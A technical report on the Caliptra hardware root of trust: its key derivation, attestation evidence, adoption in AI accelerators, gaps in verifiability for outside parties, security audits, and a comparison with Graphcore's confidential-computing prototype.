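### From a hardware secret to a chain of keys

The factory stores an encrypted 512-bit secret in each chip's fuses, and only Caliptra's hardware has the key to it. When the chip powers on, the hardware decrypts the secret, and Caliptra's read-only code derives a first key from it. Under the DICE method, each later key also depends on one more fact about the chip, such as who owns it or what firmware it loads.

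CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification gives the first two steps of the derivation, and the main specification describes the other two. In slightly simplified form, they are:

- *C₁* = KDF(*U*, "idevid_cdi")
- *C₂* = HMAC(HMAC(*C₁*, "ldevid_cdi"), *E*)
- *C₃* = HMAC(*C₂*, *H*(*F*) ‖ *s*)
- *C₄* = HMAC(*C₃*, *H*(*R*) ‖ *m*)

KDF and HMAC are keyed hash functions. Their first input is a secret. Nobody can compute the output without that secret, or work back from the output to the secret. The symbols stand for the following:

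- *U* is the decrypted hardware secret.
- *E* is a random value that the owner can burn into the chip.
- *F* is the first layer of Caliptra's firmware, which runs after the read-only code.
- *s* is the chip's security state and settings, including whether debugging is on and which keys the vendor and owner use to sign firmware.
- *R* is Caliptra's runtime firmware, which handles requests after boot.
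- *m* is a measurement of the manifest, the signed list of contents that comes with the firmware.
- *H* is the hash function SHA-384.

The results, *C₁* to *C₄*, are also secret. Caliptra uses each one to make a private key, *k*, and a matching public key, *K*, so *C₁* produces *k₁* and *K₁*. A fifth key pair serves other components of the chip.

| Private key | Name in the specification | What the key depends on | What signs the certificate for the public key |
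|---|---|---|---|
| *k₁* | IDevID | The hardware secret | The vendor's certificate authority |
| *k₂* | LDevID | The same, plus the owner's random value | *k₁* |
| *k₃* | FMC alias | The same, plus the first firmware layer and the settings | *k₂* |
| *k₄* | Runtime alias | The same, plus the runtime firmware and manifest | *k₃* |
| *k₅* | DPE leaf key | The same, plus measurements from the rest of the chip | *k₄* |

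Caliptra erases the most valuable secrets soon after using them. Before any firmware runs, the read-only code clears *U* once it has *C₁*, and clears *k₁* once it has signed the certificate for *K₂*, so an attacker who takes over the firmware cannot steal the chip's permanent identity. The first firmware layer withholds *C₃* and *k₃* from the runtime firmware for the same reason.

The owner's random value, *E*, protects against theft in the supply chain. Someone who copies *U* while a chip is on its way to a data centre can compute *k₁* and impersonate the chip. When the chip arrives, the owner burns a value into one of two 16-byte slots, and *k₂* then depends on a value the thief never saw. The owner records the new *K₂* and from then on should reject any other *K₂* for that chip, even one with a valid signature from *k₁*.

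An outside verifier gets this protection only if the owner shares its record or certifies *K₂*. An outsider who starts from the vendor's root certificate relies on *k₁*, which the thief can compute.

Caliptra also runs only firmware with the right signatures. Its read-only code uses a hash of the vendor's public keys, stored in fuses, to check the vendor's signature on the manifest, and then compares each firmware layer with its hash in the manifest. The owner must sign as well, and can burn in a hash of its own keys so that the chip accepts no other owner keys. A version counter in the fuses blocks old releases with known flaws, although another fuse can turn the counter off.

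These signatures protect an owner against a tampered update. If one company is both vendor and owner, it holds all the signing keys and can approve any firmware, so an outsider has to rely on the measurements.

The certificate for *K₃* also shows whether debugging is on. If someone opens Caliptra's debugging port, the hardware clears the key vault and replaces *U* with a publicly known value, so a chip in that state cannot sign with its real identity.

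### An example with one changed byte

The table shows what happens to Caliptra's keys and its 32 PCRs when a vendor changes one byte of the runtime firmware, signs the new release and restarts the chip. The vendor keeps the same signing keys, version number and certificate dates. For comparison, the table also shows the effect of a one-byte change to the first firmware layer, and of one to the accelerator's own firmware, which is outside Caliptra.

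| | Byte in the first firmware layer | Byte in the runtime firmware | Byte in the accelerator's own firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k₁* and *k₂*, with certificates | Same | Same | Same |
| *k₃* and certificate | New | Same | Same |
| *k₄* and certificate | New | New | Same |
| *k₅* and certificate | New | New | New, if the chip reports the change |
| PCR0 and PCR1 (first layer and settings) | New | Same | Same |
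| PCR2 and PCR3 (runtime firmware and manifest) | New | New | Same |
| PCR31 (measurements from the rest of the chip) | Same | Same | New, if the chip reports the change |

A change to the first layer also alters PCR2 and PCR3, because the manifest lists the hashes of both layers.

After the runtime change, a verifier receives the same certificates for *K₁*, *K₂* and *K₃* as before. The certificate for *K₄* contains a new public key and the 48-byte hash of the new firmware. The verifier compares this hash with its reference values.

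An operator might try to hide the change by sending the old certificate. That certificate contains the old *K₄*, and the operator would need the old *C₄* to sign with the matching private key. Caliptra produces the old *C₄* only when the hash of the old firmware goes into the formula. The new firmware receives a different *C₄* and cannot compute the old one because it does not have *C₃*.

This argument assumes that the first firmware layer hashed the runtime firmware correctly. The verifier can check which first layer ran because the certificate for *K₃* contains that layer's hash. The read-only code, which is the root of trust, produced that certificate.

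When a key changes with every update, data encrypted under the old key becomes unreadable. Caliptra therefore also makes a ladder of keys that depend on the firmware's version number, as Google's Titan chips do. The key for version *X* is a one-way function of the key for the next version, *Lₓ* = KDF(*Lₓ₊₁*), so firmware can compute older keys but not newer ones. In the example above, the version number stayed the same, so the new runtime firmware gets the same ladder key as the old one.

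### Updates without a restart

Cloud companies prefer not to restart a machine for every fix, so Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware while the chip is running. This makes evidence harder to interpret, because a chip that now runs good firmware may have run a faulty release an hour ago, and that release may have done lasting damage.

To deal with this, Caliptra keeps two measurements of its runtime firmware. PCR2 describes only the current release. PCR3 accumulates every release since the chip last powered on. Say one chip went from release A directly to C, and another went through B. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the measurements of the three releases and *P₀* the value of an empty register. In simplified form, the registers then contain:

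- PCR2 on both chips: *H*(*P₀* ‖ *c*)
- PCR3 on the first chip: *H*(*H*(*P₀* ‖ *a*) ‖ *c*)
- PCR3 on the second chip: *H*(*H*(*H*(*P₀* ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*) ‖ *c*)

A verifier also needs a log of the updates, which it replays to check whether the result matches the signed value of PCR3. Anyone can store the log, because the replay will fail if someone has deleted B or changed the order.

If B was malicious, it could have altered measurements from the rest of the chip, which Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory, but it could not have removed its own measurement from PCR3. A verifier who finds B in the log therefore has good reason to doubt the other measurements until the chip has had a cold restart.

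The owner cannot replace the first firmware layer in this way. A new first layer needs a new *k₃* and a certificate from *k₂*, and Caliptra does not keep *k₂* after boot because an attacker might steal it.

### How the rest of the chip reports its firmware

Caliptra's own firmware is a small part of what runs on an accelerator. An outside verifier will care more about the firmware that moves data, schedules work and communicates with other chips. Caliptra relies on the surrounding chip for information about most of this firmware.

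Version 1 had a single mode, now called passive mode, in which the surrounding chip manages its own boot:

1. The chip's boot code and Caliptra's read-only code start together. The chip's code waits until Caliptra is ready.
2. The chip's code loads its first piece of firmware, hashes it and sends the hash to Caliptra in a command called "stash measurement". Only then does it run the firmware.
3. That firmware hashes and reports the next piece before starting it, and so on through the boot.
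4. When the chip reaches Caliptra's own firmware, it hands the file over, and Caliptra's read-only code checks and measures it.

Caliptra can store only eight of these measurements before its runtime firmware starts. If the chip has more to report by then, it has to disable attestation until the next cold restart, because otherwise Caliptra would sign an incomplete record.

CHIPS Alliance requires the chip to report all security-sensitive code and settings, but in passive mode Caliptra cannot check that it has done so. The threat model lists two attacks on the reported measurements: someone could alter them on their way to Caliptra, or the chip could send false ones. The countermeasures column is blank for both attacks.

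For example, an accelerator might load separate firmware for its memory, its compute cores and its links to other chips. If its boot code reports measurements of only the first two, Caliptra will still sign those measurements. The signature will be valid, and nothing in the reply will show that the third measurement is missing. The vendor could then change the link firmware so that it copied a model's weights to another machine, and every PCR would stay the same.

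How much of the chip the evidence covers depends on the company that integrated Caliptra. To interpret a reply, a verifier needs that company to explain which pieces the chip measures and which code measures them. The chip's boot source code would be even better, but Caliptra's open-source licence doesn't require a vendor to publish it.

Caliptra can also check the chip's firmware against a signed list of up to 127 approved hashes, as described in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1*. The owner must sign the list, and the vendor can choose whether its own signature is also required. The chip sends Caliptra the list, then requests approval for each piece of firmware. In version 1, the chip did not have to send a list or act on the result.

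Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which the chip has a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), that runs the vendor's own firmware. Caliptra loads that firmware into the MCU's memory, hashes it and compares the hash with a signed list. The MCU cannot access this part of its memory until Caliptra approves the firmware. Caliptra therefore no longer relies on the vendor's code to measure the vendor's first large piece of firmware.

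The MCU fetches all later firmware and sends it through Caliptra's hashing circuit. CHIPS Alliance tells vendors to design the chip so that no firmware can run before Caliptra approves it, but vendors design everything outside the subsystem themselves. If a vendor wired one processor to start without approval, there would again be a gap that the evidence did not show.

### Quotes and keys for other components

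Other parts of the chip communicate with Caliptra through a mailbox, a shared area of memory for commands and replies. One command requests a quote, a signed copy of all the PCRs. The requester supplies a 32-byte nonce. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.1*, the signature on a post-quantum quote is:

*σ* = Sign(*k₃*, *H′*(PCR0 ‖ PCR1 ‖ … ‖ PCR31 ‖ *n*))

Here *σ* is the signature, *n* is the nonce and *H′* is the hash function SHA-512. A second version of the command uses a conventional signature. The verifier recomputes the hash from the PCR values and its own nonce, then checks *σ* with *K₃*. It must first reverse the bytes of the hash, because Caliptra returns them in the opposite order from most cryptographic tools.

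The reply also includes a reset counter for each PCR. According to this description, the signature covers only the PCRs and the nonce, so software between Caliptra and the verifier could change the counters without invalidating the signature.

A quote gives the chip's measurements, but the accelerator's firmware may also need its own key, for instance to sign a reply when the host challenges the accelerator over SPDM. Storing a private key in ordinary memory would be risky, so Caliptra provides keys through an interface called the DICE Protection Environment (DPE). The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment Command Response Buffer* (2025) specifies a standard hardware interface for sending commands to a DPE.

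The firmware reports a component's measurements to the DPE, which derives a private key, *k₅*, from Caliptra's runtime secret and those measurements. Caliptra signs a certificate containing the matching public key, *K₅*, the measurements and PCR3. The private key stays inside Caliptra, and the firmware sends Caliptra messages to sign. If a component's measurements change, the DPE stops using the old *k₅*, so a fresh signature shows that the measurements in the certificate are still current.

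A verifier who challenges the chip through the DPE receives six items:

1. A certificate for *K₂* and the certificates that link it to the vendor or the owner
2. The certificate for *K₃*, with the hash of the first firmware layer
3. The certificate for *K₄*, with the hash of the runtime firmware
4. The certificate for *K₅*, with PCR3 and the measurements from the rest of the chip
5. The log of updates
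6. The verifier's nonce, in a message that *k₅* has signed

The verifier checks these items roughly in this order because each depends on the ones before it. For example, the runtime firmware collects the measurements in the fourth item, so the verifier has no reason to believe those measurements if it doesn't recognise the firmware's hash in the third.

Like other boot measurements, this does not detect an attacker changing the accelerator's firmware after startup. If nothing reports the change to Caliptra, *k₅* still works.

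Neither kind of reply identifies a training job by default. However, Caliptra leaves PCR4 to PCR30 available to firmware for any purpose. A vendor could write firmware that puts the hash of each job's program into one of these registers, and the next quote would include it. A verifier would have to examine that firmware to find out what it hashed and when.

### What versions 2.0 and 2.1 added

CHIPS Alliance dates Caliptra 1.0 to March 2024 and 2.0 to July 2025. Version 1.0 identified a chip and signed its measurements, but left updates and recovery to other components. Version 2.0 adds a subsystem mode that includes both. A management controller on the circuit board can send all the firmware each time the chip starts, so the chip doesn't need its own flash memory to store it. Caliptra checks each piece as it arrives, and the chip reports a failure if a file is corrupt.

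Version 2.0 also added post-quantum signatures. A large enough quantum computer could work out a conventional private key from its public key, and then sign false evidence in the chip's name. This is a particular concern for *K₁*, because its certificate expires in the year 9999 and the chip can't replace the key. Caliptra now derives two key pairs at each step, one for the conventional algorithm ECDSA and one for ML-DSA, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. An ML-DSA signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for ECDSA. This makes the certificates larger, and version 2.1 can deliver them in chunks.

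Version 2.1 adds ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys, and OCP L.O.C.K., which manages the keys of encrypted storage drives. Vendors can also encrypt the MCU's firmware, which Caliptra helps decrypt during boot. This protects a vendor's trade secrets but leaves outsiders with less to examine.

### What an outsider can check in an open design

Anyone can download Caliptra's circuit design, read-only code and firmware under the Apache 2.0 licence. An outsider can check that the read-only code erases *k₁*, or look for a way to skip a measurement. NCC Group (2023) tested the code on GitHub and consulted the circuit design when it needed to understand the hardware. By contrast, the firm depended on Google for access for parts of its review of Private AI Compute.

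Open code could also let an outsider compute reference values without asking the vendor for them. The certificates for *K₃* and *K₄* contain hashes of the firmware itself, without the vendor's signatures, so the outsider could compile a public release and compare the hashes. This works only if the build gives the same result every time and the vendor uses the public release unchanged. CHIPS Alliance intends vendors to adopt the code without modification, and conference slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) describe the firmware as "consortium governed". The vendor still has to supply reference values for the accelerator's own firmware, which this check does not cover.

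An outsider cannot tell from the published code whether a particular chip contains it. The vendor turns the design into a physical layout, and a factory makes the chip. The CHIPS Alliance specification does not cover either step or certification. To use the Caliptra trademark, a vendor must take the main components unchanged, but this rule gives a remote verifier nothing to test. The certificate for *K₁* has "Caliptra" in its name field, but the vendor fills in that field.

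The vendor also controls how each chip gets its identity. Caliptra can generate the hardware secret with its own random-number generator, but the specification also allows equipment outside the chip to supply it. The certificate would look the same in both cases. A vendor that kept a copy of the secret, and knew how Caliptra decrypts it, could compute *k₁* and sign false evidence without touching the chip.

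Version 1.0 had another weakness at the factory, where an attacker between the chip and the certificate authority could submit a request for their own key and receive a certificate for a chip that did not exist. Version 2.0 protects the request against tampering. The vendor's certificate authority can still sign any key, including one that has never been inside a chip, and the specification does not require the vendor to publish its root certificate.

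The threat model covers many physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's voltage to make it skip an instruction, or measuring its power use to infer a key. It excludes attacks that require removing the lid of the chip's package. CHIPS Alliance wants vendors to protect the fuses well enough that reading them destroys the chip. An attacker who reads them gets one chip's secret, and would normally need to slip a counterfeit into the owner's supply chain to exploit it. An owner trying to deceive an outsider has an easier task because it already controls the building. It could destroy one chip to get the secret, then use an ordinary computer to answer the outsider's challenges with it.

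Caliptra's design leaves the chip vendor and the server operator to control who can request evidence. Caliptra's mailbox is inside the chip and has no outside connection. CHIPS Alliance's *External Mailbox (MCI Mailbox) Commands Spec* lets other parts of the chip retrieve attestation logs and manage certificates through the MCU, but a customer's request first has to reach the chip. In a rented server, the customer's nonce would travel from software on the host, across PCIe, to the accelerator's firmware and then to Caliptra, and the reply would return the same way. The operator can block the request at the host. The vendor can leave the command out of the accelerator's firmware, or accept it only from the operator's management controller.

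## Which accelerators use Caliptra and who receives their evidence

Among the accelerators from Google, Microsoft, AMD, NVIDIA and Meta, Google's TPUs have the clearest public link to Caliptra. Google names TPUs among the chips whose firmware Caliptra covers but does not say which generations. In their published accounts of Caliptra, none of these companies describes an interface that would let a customer get a Caliptra certificate chain from an accelerator.

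### Members, plans and products

A company can help run the Caliptra project without putting Caliptra in its chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and the Open Compute Project published a statement from each at the launch in October 2022. AMD's chief technology officer promised that AMD would remain an active participant, but none of the four statements named a product. CHIPS Alliance (2025) listed the same four companies as partners. The four also decide who may use the Caliptra trademark, according to CHIPS Alliance's conference slides.

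Meta and Amazon are not among Caliptra's founders, but anyone may use the design, so Meta's MTIA accelerator and Amazon's Trainium could still include it.

The founders' plans went further than their official statements. SemiAnalysis's *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips*, a newsletter article based partly on conversations with engineers at the launch, reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD to follow soon after. SemiAnalysis also expected Google and Microsoft to require Caliptra in every processor, network chip and storage controller they bought. If they did, some AMD and NVIDIA accelerators may contain Caliptra because these two large customers required it.

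There is much less evidence about finished chips. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, reports "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but does not name any chips, including Microsoft's own accelerator, Maia. Some of that adoption may be in storage drives, since Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm worked with Microsoft and Google on Caliptra's key management for such drives. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes the latest Maia as an inference chip, so its attestation would matter more for running a model than for training one.

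Axiado, which makes security processors for servers, identifies the product and the Caliptra version, which the accelerator makers' accounts of Caliptra do not. It offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit, which is not an AI accelerator, and reports that its Caliptra implementation worked with servers based on AMD EPYC processors. In an SPDM demonstration, the unit used Caliptra to manage its identity and acted as the requester, the side that requests evidence from other components.

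Trademark rules may explain some of this silence. Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* states that a manufacturer must complete a trademark audit before it can claim to use Caliptra. A chip might therefore contain Caliptra for some time before its maker can say so publicly.

In the table, "not stated" means the named source doesn't give this information. The company may still use Caliptra or have announced it elsewhere.

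| Accelerator | Role in the project | Reported plan | Caliptra in a production chip | Customer interface for a Caliptra certificate chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Founder, per Open Compute Project | Google's own chips in 2024, per SemiAnalysis | TPUs named as a type of chip, generation not stated, per Google | Not stated by Google |
| Microsoft Maia | Founder, per Open Compute Project | Microsoft's own chips in 2024, per SemiAnalysis | Not stated by Bryankel | Not stated by Bryankel |
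| AMD Instinct | Founder, per Open Compute Project | AMD chips soon after 2024, per SemiAnalysis | Not stated by Open Compute Project | Not stated by Open Compute Project |
| NVIDIA GPUs | Founder, per Open Compute Project | NVIDIA chips, date not stated, per SemiAnalysis | Not stated by Open Compute Project | Not stated by Open Compute Project |
| Meta MTIA | Not a founder, per CHIPS Alliance | Not stated by SemiAnalysis | Not stated by CHIPS Alliance | Not stated by CHIPS Alliance |

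An outside verifier also needs to know which version of Caliptra a chip contains, because nobody can change the circuits or the read-only code after manufacture. The CHIPS Alliance project page lists version 1.2 firmware as compatible with version 1.0 circuits and read-only code, but version 2.0 firmware as compatible only with version 2.0 hardware. A chip built with version 1 therefore stays in passive mode.

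Google made its statement about TPUs in September 2024, before Caliptra 2.0 came out in 2025. If a TPU in use at that time contained Caliptra, it was probably version 1. Its evidence would then be only as complete as the measurements that Google's boot code reported.

### The promise to tenants

Caliptra's founders originally said it would benefit cloud customers directly. Microsoft's 2022 announcement of the project, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, promised "trustworthy and easily verifiable attestation" and cryptographic proof of the hardware protections around confidential workloads.

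Slides from Hot Chips (2023) listed "Confidential device measurements are tenant visible" among the reasons for a consistent design. A tenant is a customer who rents part of a cloud. The diagram showed a server's processor, management controller, accelerator and network card, along with an end user and Microsoft Azure Attestation. Some components had different roots of trust and one had none. The presenters said this made servers harder to operate and worsened the customer's experience.

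Azure Attestation is Microsoft's own verification service. The slides do not specify whether the tenant would receive the accelerator's measurements or only Microsoft's verdict on them.

The presenters also argued for leaving most of a chip's design secret. They compared Caliptra to a door that records everything entering a room, whatever the room looks like inside. If outsiders could inspect Caliptra and read its record, they would have less need to inspect the whole chip. Chip makers can accept this more easily than publishing an accelerator's entire design. But it doesn't help a tenant until someone shows them the record, and Bryankel's account of version 2.1, two years later, contains no instructions for obtaining it.

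The founders may still have this aim despite the delay. Chips take years to design, and CHIPS Alliance released Caliptra 1.0 only in 2024. Standards bodies were still working on a common format for device evidence in August 2025, according to Gupta (2025).

NVIDIA gives customers evidence about its GPUs without any announced reliance on Caliptra. Google Cloud customers can obtain signed attestation from an H100, which NVIDIA was selling before Caliptra 1.0 existed. VentureBeat reports that customers will be able to verify the protections of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system cryptographically instead of relying on a contract with the cloud provider. A customer who needs evidence about an accelerator today is better served by an NVIDIA GPU such as the H100 than by a TPU, even if the TPU contains Caliptra.

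### From the chip to the customer

According to the Hot Chips slides, Caliptra "can only speak when spoken to". An attestation quote therefore reaches a customer only if other components carry it out of the chip, the server and the operator's network.

The chip's maker controls the first part of this route. The maker's firmware must report the accelerator's measurements to Caliptra and pass on requests for signatures. The chip also needs an SPDM responder, a program that answers SPDM requests from other components. In a chip with Caliptra version 2, the maker would probably run the responder on the MCU, the small processor for the maker's firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* provides a starting point for that firmware, but each maker has to adapt it to its own chip.

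The responder's reply can travel over PCIe to the host, or over a separate management connection to the baseboard management controller. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the second route for several network cards and for the NVLink6 chip, which connects GPUs. These devices answer SPDM requests over MCTP, a protocol for traffic between a server's management components. The operator controls the baseboard management controller, so a customer can use this route only if the operator forwards the nonce and the reply.

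The PCIe route gives a customer more leverage when the host runs a TEE. Gupta explains that a device assigned to a trusted virtual machine must give that machine evidence of its identity, firmware and configuration. The operator's hypervisor can still block the messages, but the virtual machine can then refuse to send data to the device, and the customer would notice the failure at once. On an ordinary virtual machine, the customer's software would usually start the job without asking for evidence, so nobody would notice that the messages were blocked.

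The cloud service, as the last step, could pass the signed reply to the customer, or check the reply itself and return "approved". It also controls whether an auditor who does not rent a machine can send a request.

To check the reply, the customer also needs a root certificate and reference values. NVIDIA provides certificates through a public web service, NVIDIA Device Identity Services. The maker of a Caliptra-based chip could do the same. Because Caliptra's certificates follow a public specification, customers could check chips from several makers with largely the same software.

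The table shows who could complete each step for a TPU and an NVIDIA GPU, both rented from Google Cloud. The steps are the same whether or not the chip uses Caliptra.

| Step | What has to happen | Who can close it for a TPU | Who can close it for an NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Firmware reports its measurements and requests a signature | Google | NVIDIA |
| SPDM responder | The chip accepts the customer's request | Google | NVIDIA |
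| Host or management controller | The nonce reaches the chip and the reply comes back | Google | Google |
| Cloud service | The customer receives the signed reply | Google | Google |
| Certificate and reference values | The customer can identify the chip and its firmware | Google | NVIDIA |

Google can withhold the GPU's reply but cannot forge it without NVIDIA's help, a stolen key or a physical attack. NVIDIA can sign a false statement but doesn't run the server. Google could withhold the TPU's reply or sign a false one by itself. Microsoft could do the same with a Maia chip in its own cloud.

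Meta designed MTIA for its own AI workloads, including the models that rank and recommend advertisements (Meta, 2024). An auditor therefore could not rent an MTIA server and send it a nonce, and would need Meta's cooperation even to reach the machine.

### The 2023 assessment of version 0.9

Microsoft hired NCC Group to assess Caliptra in August and September 2023. The review was part of Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE), an Open Compute Project programme in which approved firms review the security of data-centre hardware and firmware. NCC Group had been helping to design the programme since May, including its test methods and reports.

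*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) is NCC Group's full report on its review of Caliptra version 0.9. Two consultants spent a total of 30 person-days on the review, and two colleagues oversaw or observed their work. The consultants examined the read-only code, the first firmware layer and the runtime firmware. The circuit design was outside the formal scope, although they briefly checked the circuits that handle conventional signatures.

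The consultants identified 26 vulnerabilities. The most serious was in the read-only code that checks firmware. Malicious components elsewhere in the chip could interfere with the check and make Caliptra approve a clean file but load a different one. This would have undermined the evidence as well as the boot process, because a verifier relies on Caliptra to measure the firmware that actually runs.

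Several other flaws affected the DICE Protection Environment, the interface that gives keys to the rest of the chip. The interface keeps a separate record, called a context, for each user. Changes to one context could affect the measurements in another, and an attacker could corrupt the relationships between contexts. A verifier might then have received a valid signature over the wrong set of measurements.

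Caliptra's developers fixed all the reported vulnerabilities by 13 October 2023, and NCC Group checked the fixes. The consultants praised the decision to write the firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. They found only one memory-corruption problem, which had low impact. But the firmware contained hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, in which Rust's usual protections do not fully apply, and the consultants did not have time to review them all.

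Kisliakov and colleagues had more reservations about fault injection, a physical attack that makes a chip skip an instruction or misread a value. Caliptra's software defences covered only parts of the read-only code and did not protect reads from memory. They noted that an attacker who has a device for a long time can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, and they considered hardware sensors more effective than software defences. For an outside verifier, the operator is that kind of attacker, since it can keep the chip in its own building for years.

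The assessment also found that Caliptra 0.9 had no verifiable way to measure the code that loaded its firmware. In the only mode that version supported, another part of the chip did the loading. Kisliakov and colleagues concluded that the loading code was the real starting point for the chip's measurements, and they recommended finishing a mode in which Caliptra would load its own firmware from flash memory. Version 2.0's subsystem mode addresses part of the problem.

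Although the code was open, the consultants had to compare Caliptra with an older version of the DICE Protection Environment standard because only members of the Trusted Computing Group had access to the current draft.

### Reviews of later versions

Version 0.9 came before the first formal release, so the 2023 assessment does not directly cover any version from 1.0 onwards. In its 2025 slides, CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra as SAFE-audited and lists the circuit design, read-only code and firmware as covered. NCC Group had excluded the circuit design from its review, so this implies at least one more review. The slides do not include the reviewer's name, the version reviewed or the findings.

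Bryankel also mentions independent reviews by SAFE providers. He writes that the project publishes the code, documentation, validation results, tests and coverage reports for every release. Outside firms carry out formal verification, which checks mathematically that a circuit has specified properties. An outsider could use this material to judge how thoroughly the project tested a release, but the blog post does not list the properties the firms verified.

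Caspia Technologies (2026) announced in May that it had disclosed some details of its own audit of Caliptra. Caspia sells software that analyses circuit designs and mentioned the audit while promoting a new version. The audit is weaker evidence than a commissioned review with a published scope, although a commercial tool may well find flaws that human reviewers miss.

Flaws have since been found in the newer versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in version 2.1's read-only code. An attacker who already controlled the MCU could alter the firmware, and attestation could keep reporting the approved version. As in the most serious finding from 2023, Caliptra could check one thing and run another. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes a less serious flaw in versions 2.0 and 2.1, in which permission to debug one chip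 could also work on others that share the same unlocking authority.

Fixing the read-only code in the public repository does not repair chips that have already been manufactured. A verifier who receives evidence from such a chip needs to know which version of the read-only code the chip contains and whether the chip's maker has blocked the attack another way. Without that information, the verifier cannot be sure that a correct firmware hash describes the firmware that is running.

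A review of Caliptra's public code also leaves out the chip maker's own work, such as its boot code and the connections between Caliptra and other components. Keysight notes that many manufacturers combine the trademark audit with a SAFE review of their own implementation. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), its SAFE review clients receive a confidential full report and a digitally signed short report for publication. The firm recommends that a review of a root of trust cover the circuit design or include fault injection tests, ideally both.

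Outsiders could learn from a signed short report on a particular TPU or Maia chip that the chip contains Caliptra, which version it uses and whether the reviewer examined the maker's boot code. A customer would still have to trust the reviewer and the maker about anything in the confidential report, including which of the accelerator's firmware files Caliptra measures.

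## Experiments with accelerators that attest to outsiders

Researchers have used other designs to build working prototypes in which a customer receives evidence from an AI accelerator, whereas published accounts of Caliptra do not show this. Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore described one prototype in 2022, and a team from Huawei and ETH Zurich described another in 2024. Both were built to find out whether an accelerator could prove its state to an outsider and how much this would slow it down. The nearest commercial equivalent is NVIDIA's H100 GPU, from which customers can already request a signed report.

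### Graphcore's IPU prototype

In *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022) present ITX, a set of additions that turn Graphcore's entire accelerator, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), into a TEE. They assume that an attacker controls all the software on the host and has physical access to the machine. ITX needs no TEE on the host, so the host can use any processor. The additions take up less than 1% of the IPU.

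The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the circuit board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). When it first powers on, it generates a secret that nobody can read from outside, including Graphcore. At each later boot it derives three keys by the DICE method:

- The card identity key depends only on the secret, so it never changes.
- The platform identity key also depends on the hash of the CCU's updatable bootloader.
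- The attestation key depends on the hash of the CCU's main firmware as well, and it signs the reports.

Caliptra's keys follow a similar pattern, but its read-only code erases the chip's permanent private key before any firmware runs. In the Graphcore prototype, by contrast, the updatable bootloader handles the card identity key, so a malicious bootloader could use the key to certify itself as an approved version. The main defence against this is that the CCU runs only bootloaders that Graphcore has signed. Vaswani and colleagues describe a safer variant that keeps the key in unchangeable code, but they did not build it.

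#### What the report contains

ITX lets several parties train a model together without trusting one another. The model's developer compiles the training program and a manifest, which contains a hash of the program for each IPU and a schedule for loading the parties' keys. Each data owner encrypts its data with its own key. The host stores and moves these files but cannot read them.

To start a job, the CCU puts the IPU into a trusted mode that blocks the host from its memory and settings. It erases the memory, measures the settings and signs a report with four parts:

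- a measurement of the IPU's configuration registers
- a measurement of the small program that will load the training program
- a measurement of the manifest
- a hash of the details of this run, including the CCU's new public key, any checkpoint from which training resumes, the parties' certificates, the party that supplies each stream of data and the parties that will receive the trained model

The manifest determines much of what the chip will do, because Graphcore's compiler decides in advance what each core computes and when the cores exchange data. A GPU takes instructions from the host's software throughout a job, so a verifier would learn less about what the GPU will do from a hash of its program.

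The IPU rejects data altered in transit, and the report identifies the party responsible for each stream. But the report does not contain a hash of the training data, so a data owner could encrypt different records from the ones it had promised, and the report would look the same.

#### What a remote party checks

Before releasing the key to its data, each party makes four checks:

1. The certificate chain leads to Graphcore's root certificate, and Graphcore has not revoked any certificate in it.
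2. The card identity key is one that Graphcore has certified.
3. The hashes of the bootloader and of the board controller's firmware match approved versions, which signed update certificates list.
4. The manifest and the details of the run are the ones that the party agreed to.

A party that distrusts the developer can compile the training program itself and compare the result. Each party also contributes a new public key, which serves as a nonce for the run. An operator would gain little by replaying an old report, because the CCU creates a new private key each time and could not decrypt a reply to the old report.

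Vaswani and colleagues are not quite clear about who would approve the firmware. They give this task to Graphcore in one passage and to "the cloud provider's Graphcore Firmware CA" in another. If the cloud provider issues the update certificates, it chooses the reference values for its own machines.

#### Gaps in the prototype

The CCU was supposed to compare the hash of the decrypted training program with the manifest, but the prototype omitted this step. A dishonest developer could therefore have obtained a report about the agreed manifest and then loaded a different program. The prototype also could not resume from a protected checkpoint, which any long training run has to do after a failure.

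The CCU connects to the IPU through another microcontroller, the board controller. Someone with probes on that connection could steal the parties' keys or alter the measurement of the controller's firmware. Vaswani and colleagues propose to fix this by moving the CCU into the IPU.

The design allows for jobs on several chips, with a separate program hash for each. The board had two IPUs, but the software supported only one. The links between IPUs were unencrypted, so an attacker with physical access could have changed the data passing between them.

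#### Speed

The researchers trained ResNet networks, which recognise images, on a standard set of 60,000 tiny pictures. The largest, ResNet-110, took 1,123 seconds with ITX and 1,089 without it, an overhead of 3%. The overhead for the smallest, ResNet-20, was 58%. The abstract's figure of less than 5% holds for ResNet-110 but not for ResNet-20.

Nearly all the extra time went into loading keys into the encryption hardware. The encryption itself accounted for 1.3% of the overhead, and the researchers expected better firmware to remove most of the rest. Even at a reduced clock speed, the protected IPU trained these networks 13 to 17 times faster than a 48-core AMD machine using SEV-SNP.

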